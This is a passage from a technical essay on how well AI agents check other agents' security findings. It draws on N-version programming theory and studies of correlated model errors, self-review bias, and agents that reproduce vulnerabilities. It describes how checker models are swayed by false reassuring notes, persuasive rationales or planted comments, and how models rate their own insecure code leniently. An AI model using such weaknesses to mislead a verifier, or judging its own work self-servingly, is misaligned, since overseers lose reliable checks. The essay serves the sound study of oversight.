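In both cases the checker is wrong about 98 of the 980 harmless locations. With shared errors, 49 of those are among the 98 that the first agent flagged, and the other 49 are spread over the 882 that it didn't flag. Either checker would have a false-alarm rate of 10% on a benchmark that samples harmless code at random.

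### Where shared errors come from

Two agents can make the same mistake for several reasons, and isolation deals with only some of them. The examples in this table come from variations on the invoice service.

| Cause | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's reasoning persuades the checker | Two hours of notes make the crash seem expected | Withholding the conversation and the rationale |
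| Leftover state | The upload check is still switched off | A new copy of the service, started from the snapshot |
| The same training | Both agents overlook the same protection | A different model, but only in part |
| The same misleading documentation | An outdated comment describes an internal function as open to customers | No form of isolation, if both agents read the same repository |
| The same wrong threat model | Both agents count a crash that only an administrator can cause | No form of isolation |
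| The same faulty oracle | Both agents treat any rejected upload as a crash | No form of isolation, if both agents use the same rule |

Even if the checker can't see the first agent's conversation and the argument in it, it still reads the wording of the claim. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) examines how the text around code affects the verdicts of language models that look for vulnerabilities. For example, a model may be less likely to report a flaw if it reads that a long-time contributor wrote the code. Labelling a finding "critical" could similarly sway a checker, so it makes sense to leave both the severity rating and the rationale out of the handover.

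How much earlier conclusions sway a reviewer is less certain than the designers of these systems tend to assume. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which the later stages of a review pipeline had access to the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. But in the main experiment, a model that reviewed its own work in a fresh conversation did not do significantly better than one that kept the old conversation. A fresh conversation may help little if the same model would misread the material anyway.

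Starting the agents from a snapshot removes leftover state more completely, but the agents then share the snapshot. If somebody built it with the upload check switched off, every agent will see the same false crash.

Shared training is harder to detect. A checker that accepts many of its own model's errors may be lenient with every model's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, describes a way to tell these two explanations apart. Six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical model then adjusts for how lenient each judge is and how convincing each model's wrong answers are. If a judge still accepts its own wrong answers more readily than other models', general leniency can't be the reason, but the cause could be either a shared blind spot or a familiar style of answer.

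Running the reproduction agent on a different model from the exploitation agents should make their errors less likely to coincide, but choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that errors were less correlated on average between model families than within them, but the two ranges overlapped substantially.

A careful reproduction can still confirm a false finding if both agents misunderstand the threat model in the same way. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports many false positives in web applications even though the verification included running the PoCs. In one case, an agent concluded that a user could reach another user's data through OAuth, a standard for granting access to accounts, but the application's business rules entitled both users to the same data. A second agent in a clean container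 would also have retrieved the data and, unless told the rule, would probably have confirmed the finding.

The same problem arises outside security. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted research in economic theory, warns that a false step would go undetected if the agent proposing a result and the agent checking it both accepted the step, and that a numerical check that happened to work only for the one random seed tried would also go undetected. In the invoice case, a rule that counts every rejected upload as a crash would confirm the finding no matter how many clean containers we used. To expose the mistake, we would have to change the rule or try it on an upload that the service should reject.

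### Separate programmers, shared bugs

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two particular programs fail together on one input in a million.

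Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart doesn't make the failures independent. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of possible programs that would fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, they both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². To find how often they fail together in use, we average over all the inputs:

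P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, and two programs whose authors never spoke will still fail together more often than they would by chance. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too.

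The checker with shared errors could arise in this way. Suppose that 20% of the harmless locations are confusing, that half of all agents misread each confusing location, and that every agent reads the rest correctly. Each agent then errs on 10% of harmless locations. Two agents both err on 5% of them (0.2 × 0.5²), so their errors have a correlation of 0.44, even though neither has seen the other's work. Hiding more of the first agent's notes would not reduce this correlation, because it comes from the code.

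A different way of working might help. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the checker also finds 20% of harmless locations confusing, independently of which ones confuse the first agent. About 4% of locations then confuse both, and both agents err on the same 1%, as they would if their errors were independent. If the two sets of confusing locations didn't overlap at all, no false finding would get through.

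The best theoretical argument for a reproduction agent is that running a program is a different method from reading it, and code that is confusing to read may be easy to test. However, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that if method B is much less reliable than method A, a pair of programs using both methods can fail more often than a pair that uses A twice. It also says that nobody can assume independence, let alone negative covariance, without measuring it.

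The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the 241 results that each program produced per test with those of a heavily tested reference version.

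Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 tests with more than one failure.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one program checked whether three points lie on a straight line but covered only one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which had already been debugged in earlier work.

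Knight and Leveson also caution that their experiment involved one fairly small program and that the result may not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only whether failures were independent. Rejecting independence does not make redundancy useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs that voted on each answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

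### How far the comparison holds for two runs of one model

The theory treats each program as a random draw from all the programs people might write. Two runs of the same language model are also random draws, but from a much narrower population. In the extreme case, a model would misread the same 10% of harmless locations on every run and never misread the others. Then θ would always be 0 or 1, the correlation would be 1, and a checker running the same model would accept all 98 false findings. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, so the correlation should be below 1.

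*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs. It used the original specification and tested 48 programs, written in three languages by five coding agents running various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. The agents came from different companies, but in 87 of the 158 pairs where programs by different agents both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

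The most common mistake was again in the geometry. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Another disagreement came from an ambiguity in how the specification treats angles, which is the closest the experiment came to misleading documentation. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

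That experiment used one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so it can't show how similar repeated runs are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) took several samples from each of 12 models on 224 programming problems. They compared how much voting improved reliability with how much it would have done so if failures were independent. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of that possible improvement overall, but only 24% when all five came from the same model.

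Changing the prompt made little difference. Groups written under a single prompting strategy achieved 42% of the possible improvement, and groups with mixed strategies achieved 44%. This is some reason to doubt that different instructions make a checker independent, but the evidence is weak because none of the prompts asked a model to disprove somebody else's claim. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. That is discouraging for security work, where the inputs that matter are typically edge cases like the invoice with an impossible length.

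Groups of five programs from a single model solved more problems by vote than mixed groups did (94% versus 91%), probably because the stronger models supplied more of the programs good enough to include. Choosing a weak model as the checker just because it is different could therefore do more harm than good.

These experiments differ from the checking of findings in two ways. The programmers and coding agents all did the same task, whereas a reproduction agent does a different one. It has to make the target fail, and misreading the length check won't make a clean copy of the invoice service crash. The coding experiments therefore probably overstate how often a reproduction agent would repeat a mistake about what the code does. On the other hand, the programmers didn't see each other's answers, while the reproduction agent starts from another agent's claim. Running the program doesn't protect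 against mistakes about who the attacker is or what a user is entitled to see, and two runs of one model may agree on these nearly every time.

### Why more checkers add little

Repeating a mediocre check can raise precision, but it lowers recall. Suppose a finding must pass several checkers, each of which accepts 90% of the real findings it receives and half of the false ones, as in the shared-errors example. It takes four of them to raise precision to 66%, slightly better than one checker with independent errors, and by then recall has fallen to 59%.

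That calculation is generous, because it assumes that the fourth checker is as good at rejecting false findings as the first. The false findings that reach it have already passed three similar checks, so they tend to be the ones that such checkers misjudge. Han considers a case where half of the candidates are right at the start, each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two checks of a wrong candidate is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted candidates are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% that would be wrong if the checks were independent.

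Some false findings may pass every check. Suppose 30 of the 98 false findings come from a misunderstanding of the threat model that all the checkers share. Each check removes 90% of the other 68, along with 10% of the real findings.

| Number of checks | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 1 | 16.2 | 36.8 | 31% |
| 2 | 14.6 | 30.7 | 32% |
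| 4 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 28% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 30.0 | 17% |

After the second check, each further check lowers precision, because it still rejects some real findings while almost all the remaining false ones are the 30 that no checker rejects. Even if the checkers never rejected a real finding, precision could not rise above 18 out of 48, or 37.5%. Han proves that such a ceiling exists whenever some errors pass every check.

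Taking a majority vote is gentler on real findings, because one mistaken rejection no longer kills a finding, but it has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To work out how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli uses the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

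where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. Weighting the votes by accuracy or combining them with a standard statistical method recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli's correct answers are the majority opinions of 100 people, who disagree on many of the items. A crash leaves less room for opinion, so the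 figures for reproduction agents may be better, but whether an attacker was entitled to do something can be as debatable as the meaning of a sentence.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding voters can even make the wrong answer more likely, which happens when more than half of the population fails on an input. Suppose 60% of agents would accept a certain false finding. One agent accepts it 60% of the time, a majority of three accepts it about 65% of the time, and the probability approaches 100% as the panel grows.

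Han concludes that, once checks are strongly correlated, changing the kind of check is better than adding another. That could mean using a model from a different family, an external tool or a new source of evidence. For the 30 findings in the table, the most useful new source might be the engineer who runs the service, who could say in a minute whether customers are supposed to have that access.

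## Experiments on models that check other models' claims

A reviewing agent, which reads code without running the attack, is easier to test on thousands of cases than a reproduction agent. But it may make more mistakes, because it can't discover that it misread the code by seeing the attack fail.

### Filtering the false alarms of conventional scanners

*Sifting the Noise* measured how well agents recognise false alarms from conventional scanners, which analyse source code without running it. It compared three frameworks that let a model work on a code repository (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent), each with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. As a baseline, each model also gave a verdict in one step, from the flagged file and the scanner's warning.

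The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a planted vulnerability and 1,325 do not. Between them, four scanners flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. After SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the alarms, 6.3% of the harmless programs were still classed as vulnerable. When the same model answered in one step instead of working as an agent, the figure was 23.0%. GPT-5 also did better as an agent, but DeepSeek did worse, with 13.1% to 15.8% as an agent and 11.2% in one step.

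DeepSeek got worse because it stopped answering the original question. In 145 cases it correctly dismissed an alarm in one step but called the program vulnerable when it used SWE-agent. It had often found some other weakness, such as a cookie without a protective setting, and counted that as confirmation of the alarm. Cloudflare's rule that a validator can't file its own findings would not catch this error, because the agent files nothing new and only confirms the old finding for the wrong reason.

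The best combination also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real vulnerabilities it reviewed, or 22%. The losses were very uneven.

| Type of vulnerability | Share of real cases wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie sent without the secure setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77.1% |
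| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

In the first four rows, the agent can follow an attacker's input through the code to the place where it does harm. In the other rows, the agent must judge what counts as a vulnerability. For example, it may recognise an outdated hashing algorithm but still dismiss the alarm as advice about good practice.

Overall, the agent accepted about 78% of the real vulnerabilities and 6% of the false alarms, so its approval multiplied the odds that an alarm was real by about 12. For command injection the factor was about 60. A reproduction agent's reviewer probably could not match these figures on findings from another language model. A scanner may raise a false alarm because it can't determine which of two stored values a program retrieves. A language model can easily correct that error, but it is less likely to correct one it would have made itself.

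The scanners also shared many errors, so their mistakes were not independent even though the products came from different makers. Three scanners flagged the same 710 harmless programs, and all four flagged another 36.

Results on real code depended heavily on the model. *Sifting the Noise* tested models on 50 alarms from open-source Java projects, of which 31 were false. OpenHands with GPT-5 recognised 93.3% of the false alarms but also dismissed about two-thirds of the real ones. OpenHands with DeepSeek dismissed no real alarms but recognised only 38.7% of the false ones. A team that compared the models only by how many alarms they removed would choose GPT-5 and miss most of its real vulnerabilities.

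A third test used 50 alarms from five C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. The fixes were newer than Claude Sonnet 4's training data, so the model could not have memorised them. With SWE-agent, it recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed one of the 28 real ones. It recognised only 8 of the 22 when it had to answer in one step, and did no better when given all the files the agent had opened. When the agent could not move between files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. The sample is small and some of the alarms concerned unused variables, which are of little use to an attacker, but the ability to look things up clearly mattered. An experiment that gives one checker better tools than another is therefore a poor test of the value of isolation.

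### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice exam questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

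Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites Goel and colleagues for the finding that similarity makes a weaker model less useful as a supervisor of a stronger one.

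The 60% figure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't mean that a second model would repeat 60% of the first one's mistakes. A verdict on a security finding usually has only one possible wrong answer, so two mistaken checkers will usually agree. For a security team, the important number is how often both checkers are mistaken.

Faults in the test can also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six more. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. In a security benchmark, a harmless function mislabelled as vulnerable would have the same effect.

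*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, from November 2026, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. It tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false statements. To compare families, it used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Choosing the second model from another family reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

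The benefit is small because the overlap also depends on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Leaving it at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers the overlap to 6.3%. In the experiment, the overlap ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs of models, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two came from the same family.

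Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer advantage in having a model from a different family check the answers. They had models solve problems from nine benchmarks, mostly in maths, logic and general knowledge, and judge their own and each other's answers. They then measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

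In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, both models judged statements that neither had written, whereas Lu and colleagues had one model judge what another had produced. The second task is closer to checking a finding and gives a model more opportunity to accept reasoning because it resembles its own. But some of the cross-family advantage may come from the averaging, because a strong model that checks many others mostly checks weaker ones, whose mistakes may be easier to spot and whose answers leave more room for improvement.

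Neither study used security findings, so neither shows which second model a team should use. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A team could measure this correlation on its own past findings that engineers have already settled, then choose an accurate model whose errors overlap little with the finder's.

A team can detect some shared errors even without settled cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tests both models on a statement and its opposite, separately. For the invoice parser, these could be "a customer's upload can reach this function" and "no customer's upload can reach this function". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one mistake. In the paper's tests on ordinary text answers, this method revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, after correction for the models' tendency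 to say yes. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that pattern looks the same as agreement on the truth.

### Starting a new conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models to see whether each judges the same code differently when it appears to be the model's own earlier work. In one test, a model wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same reply, in the next reply, or in a new conversation where the user presented the fix.

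GPT-5 judged its own fixes clearly better in a new conversation. Given a random pair of one working and one failing fix, it rated the working one higher about 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% in the next reply and 89% in the same reply. In the last two formats, it was too generous mainly towards its failing fixes. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, it did equally well in every format, even when the conversation presented the fix as Claude's own. Staying in the same conversation seems to reduce accuracy most when the model actually wrote what it is judging.

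In a second test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the source code that encouraged models to write insecure fixes, such as ones open to SQL injection, and kept only the fixes that followed the bad advice. Models rated these fixes as less risky when they judged them in the conversation that produced them than in a new one, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve them. Because every fix was insecure, the higher risk ratings in the new conversation could reflect either better judgement or general harshness. The test that included both working and failing fixes can separate these explanations, and it showed that the new conversation did improve judgement.

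Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its risk ratings. The averages typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the fix to the model itself, another model or nobody. Hiding the finder's name from a checker is therefore probably much less useful than starting a new conversation.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported weaker results. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

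| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| A new conversation with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| The old conversation, first review | 27.1% |
| A new conversation with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| The old conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant, and those reviews also differed in language. Song had earlier reported that review in a new conversation worked better than a single review in the old one. That result disappeared when Song excluded one of the three runs, whose records might not have been genuine model output. *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song's other test of new conversations, also found no significant advantage.

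Khullar and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their models rated one piece of code, while Song's searched a whole document for unspecified errors. A model can miss an error in a long document because the error is hard to notice, whether or not the model remembers writing the document. Song also cites Tsui, who found that 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when somebody else presented them. A reproduction agent receives one specific claim, so its task is closer to the one Khullar and colleagues tested.

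Reviews in a new conversation scored worse with the original request than without it (p = 0.057, just short of the usual threshold for significance). This is weak evidence that knowing the author's goal makes a reviewer less critical. It doesn't directly test withholding the author's reasoning, because the request came from the user.

Letting the checker question the author does not seem to help. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had a reviewer ask questions about the same 30 pieces of work. A new session of the model answered them, and another reviewer, given the answers, searched for errors again. The second round raised the average number of real errors found from 2.6 to 3.0, but the number of false ones rose from 5.2 to 8.5. Some reviewers began criticising the answers instead of the work, and telling them not to helped only a little. An agent with one finding to check is under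 less pressure to invent more errors, but it could still start disputing the finder's explanations.

### Showing the checker somebody else's conclusions

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, varied only the notes that a model reads alongside the code. They took functions with known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, and wrote a program that lists each risky operation and the checks that protect it. Models then looked for vulnerabilities with true notes, false reassurances that a missing check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

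False reassurances reduced accuracy the most. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they were falsely reassuring. Of seven models that Liu and Gao tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they helped deepseek-chat. It cleared 67% of the repaired functions when the notes were true and 79% when a note falsely said that a check was missing, because the false alarm made it look for the check, which it usually found.

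In an ordinary review, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false reassurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each note, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false reassurances, so it was not simply unable to recognize false reassurances. In the ordinary review, it seems to have treated a note that a check existed as a reason to stop looking.

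This is fairly good news for anyone who checks security findings, because a finding warns of a problem. After reading in the invoice report that nothing checks the length in the header, a reviewing agent will probably look for such a check and may find the one in the upload code. Notes that make further work look unnecessary, such as "I have already tested the upload page and it passes files on unchanged", may be more dangerous, but Liu and Gao did not test them. Their false notes were also short statements from a program, and a model's two-hour argument might be more persuasive.

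Bare verdicts had a different effect in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, which told models that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when the label was "VULNERABLE" than when it was "SAFE", but also 32 points more of the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 instead flagged 9 and 11 points fewer, respectively, as if treating the label as unreliable. A model can check a claim about line 40 against the code, but "VULNERABLE" gives it nothing specific to check. This is another reason to keep labels such as "critical" out of the handover.

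Liu and Gao also tried checking the notes in a separate call. The model first compared each note with the code, and the main review then received the results, including a list of contradicted notes. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false reassurances. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. Earlier in development, hiding the contradicted notes had helped less than showing them marked as contradicted.

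The idea goes back to Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method for reducing false statements in a model's answers. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers those questions independently of the draft, and then revises the draft. Liu and Gao say this independence is essential to the method. Their version applies the same principle to another tool's claims, checking them against the code.

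### Telling the checker to disprove the claim

Anthropic and ProjectDiscovery tell their checkers to assume that a finding is false. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* is the closest test of wording. It asked eight models either to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations. The second wording increased the flagged share of vulnerable functions by about 20 percentage points on average and the flagged share of repaired functions by about 18.

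The wording therefore affected how readily the models flagged code much more than how well they told good code from bad. Some models also flagged a vulnerable function for a reason unrelated to its real flaw. An instruction to disprove a finding might instead make a checker reject more findings, both true and false.

Even that can make a list more precise, but it loses real findings. In the invented example, the checker with shared errors accepts 90% of real findings and 50% of false ones. If a sceptical instruction lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, the checker passes 12.6 of the 18 real findings and 29.4 of the 98 false ones. Precision rises from 25% to 30%, while recall falls from 81% to 63%. A team that looked only at precision could mistake this for better judgement.

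Instructions that seem to work may also fail on new cases. Liu and Gao tried four approaches on their first set of functions. The best was to present reassurances as claims still to be verified, which raised detection from 64% to 82%. On a second set, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, and the difference was not significant. A security team that adjusts its sceptical prompt until it performs well on last month's findings could easily find that it performs worse on new ones.

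### Three changes that teams often make together

When a team adds a checker, it often starts a new conversation, switches to a different model and tells the new agent to disprove the finding, all at once. If the results improve, the team can't tell which change was responsible. The experiments above partly separate these changes, but there is little evidence on security.

| Change | Tested on security tasks | Tested on other tasks |
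|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Khullar and colleagues: models rated their own insecure fixes as riskier. Liu and Gao: checking notes in a separate call clearly helped one of two models | Khullar and colleagues: better at telling working fixes from failing ones. Song: no established advantage over one review in the old conversation |
| Different model | *Sifting the Noise* compared models as checkers, but the alarms came from conventional scanners | Lu and colleagues: largest gains across families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*: little change in shared mistakes |
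| Instruction to disprove | *Words Speak Louder Than Code*: a related change of wording moved correct and false alarms together. Liu and Gao: a promising instruction failed on new functions | Not tested in these experiments |

Using a different model for the check and hiding the earlier conversation from it may partly substitute for each other. Khullar and colleagues found that the earlier conversation distorted ratings most when a model judged its own work, and much less when it judged another model's. A team that already checks with a different model may gain little more from hiding the conversation.

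None of these studies tested a checker on a real exploitation agent's findings while varying only how much of that agent's conversation the checker saw. Liu and Gao come closest, but their models reviewed single functions and received notes from a program. Khullar and colleagues varied the conversation, but their models judged fixes, and a model that overrates its own fixes may not overrate its own findings. Anthropic found that agents checking their own findings made the opposite mistake and discarded real ones.

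### An experiment on isolation alone

To isolate the effect, experimenters could have one model search programs whose vulnerabilities they know, and save every finding it reports. The findings should be the model's own, because planted errors may be easier to recognise than its real ones. Experts would first determine which findings are real. The same model would then check each finding under four conditions.

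| Condition | What the checker sees |
|---|---|
| Continued conversation | Everything, in the conversation that produced the finding |
| Pasted transcript | The same text, as a document in a new conversation |
| Claim with rationale | The claim, the PoC and the finder's written argument, in a new conversation |
| Claim only | The claim and the PoC, in a new conversation |

Every check would start from the same clean snapshot, with the same tools, instructions and step limit. All four conditions would exclude the finder's edited files, because a leftover change in the upload code could be mistaken for the effect of a persuasive argument. A separate experiment could restore those files and keep the conversation hidden.

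The first two conditions contain the same information, so comparing them would show whether it matters that the model seems to be continuing its own work. The last two differ only in the argument. The middle two differ in length as well as content, and models often do worse with long texts. A further condition could separate the effects of length and content by adding an unrelated transcript of the same length to the claim.

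Experimenters should report the share of real findings and the share of false findings that the checker accepts, as well as its overall accuracy, because a checker that only became stricter would accept fewer of both. They should also run each check several times, because the same model can give different verdicts on the same finding.

If 20% of the false findings pass only in the continued conversation and 10% pass only when the checker sees just the claim, the experimenters would need about 230 false findings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many of the findings came from the same program. With the mix in the invented example, a set with 230 false findings would include only about 42 real ones. That is probably too few to show whether isolation also makes the checker reject real vulnerabilities, so the experimenters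 would have to collect more real findings from further searches.

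## Experiments on reproducing a vulnerability from a report

When a reproduction agent can't make a program fail, the finding may be false, or the agent may not be capable enough to reproduce it. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how often such agents succeed when the vulnerability is real. Researchers have measured this by giving agents partial information about published vulnerabilities and counting how many they trigger. The success rates range from below 10% to above 90%, depending mainly on the model and on how much the agent has to set up for itself.

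### How much to tell the agent

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system, also called AXE, that received only the type of weakness and the file and line numbers of the suspect code. The system could read the application's source code and attack a running copy, but it had no description of the flaw, no PoC and no fix.

AXE divides the work among several agents. The Strategist plans the attack, the Explorer looks things up in the source code, and the Exploiter sends the web requests. After each attempt, a separate program checks for signs of success, such as a new administrator account, and the Strategist revises the plan if it finds none. In one case, AXE tried to register an account with administrator rights and failed because its request lacked a one-time code from the registration page. The Explorer found this requirement in the code, and a later attempt worked.

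The test used CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. AXE ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the comparison between systems matters more than the percentages.

| System | Information | Exploited in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | Weakness type, location, source code | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| A single agent | The same | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| AXE without the report or source code | The running application only | 4 of 40 (10%) |
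| Two earlier attack agents | The running application only | 4 of 40 each (10%) |

Sajadi and colleagues attribute the rise from 10% to 17.5% to the small handover of weakness type and location. But the single agent also had the source code, so we can't tell how much the handover alone contributed. The rise was also only three vulnerabilities. The two versions of AXE give a firmer comparison, because the informed version exploited all four vulnerabilities that the other did and eight more. But the informed version, too, had the source code, along with an agent to read it.

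*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by always giving agents the source code and varying what other information they received. Its benchmark contains 1,507 memory errors in C and C++ projects. With the source code alone, an agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of them. A short description, typically about 24 words, raised this to 9.4%. Adding a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed raised it to 13.1%, and adding the fix raised it to 17.1%.

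In *CVE-Genie*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) withheld information about 15 vulnerabilities that their system, also called CVE-Genie, reproduced consistently when it had everything. The system reproduced 11 of them without the security advisories, 10 without the fix and 9 from the description alone. A newly found vulnerability has no advisory or official fix, so the agent reproducing it starts closer to having only the description.

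The exploitation agent can make up much of the difference by passing on its PoC, the location of the flaw and the record of the crash. The reproduction agent can test these facts, unlike the exploitation agent's argument for believing the finding. The experiments therefore support passing on plenty of facts, even if the exploitation agent leaves out all of its reasoning.

However, a weakness type alone can mislead the agent. In four of AXE's failures, the agent assumed the textbook attack for the type it had received. For example, it might assume that a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker escape the intended folder, only allowed reading files, when the real flaw allowed creating or deleting them. Stating the expected effect in the handover, as the invoice report does, would avoid this.

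AXE doesn't always need the exact location of a vulnerability to find it. Sajadi and colleagues also gave it nine warnings from a conventional scanner about Letta, a platform for AI agents. Three of them led AXE to the same known vulnerability, although only one pointed to the vulnerable line. A fourth warning flagged code that was harmless because it accepted only names from a fixed list, but AXE found and exploited a different flaw nearby. That discovery was useful but didn't confirm the warning, so a system that counts any successful attack as a reproduction would have marked a false claim as true.

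### Why attempts fail

CVE-Genie collects the public information about a vulnerability, builds the vulnerable version of the software in a new virtual machine, writes a PoC and writes a program to check whether the PoC worked. Ullah and colleagues ran it on 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

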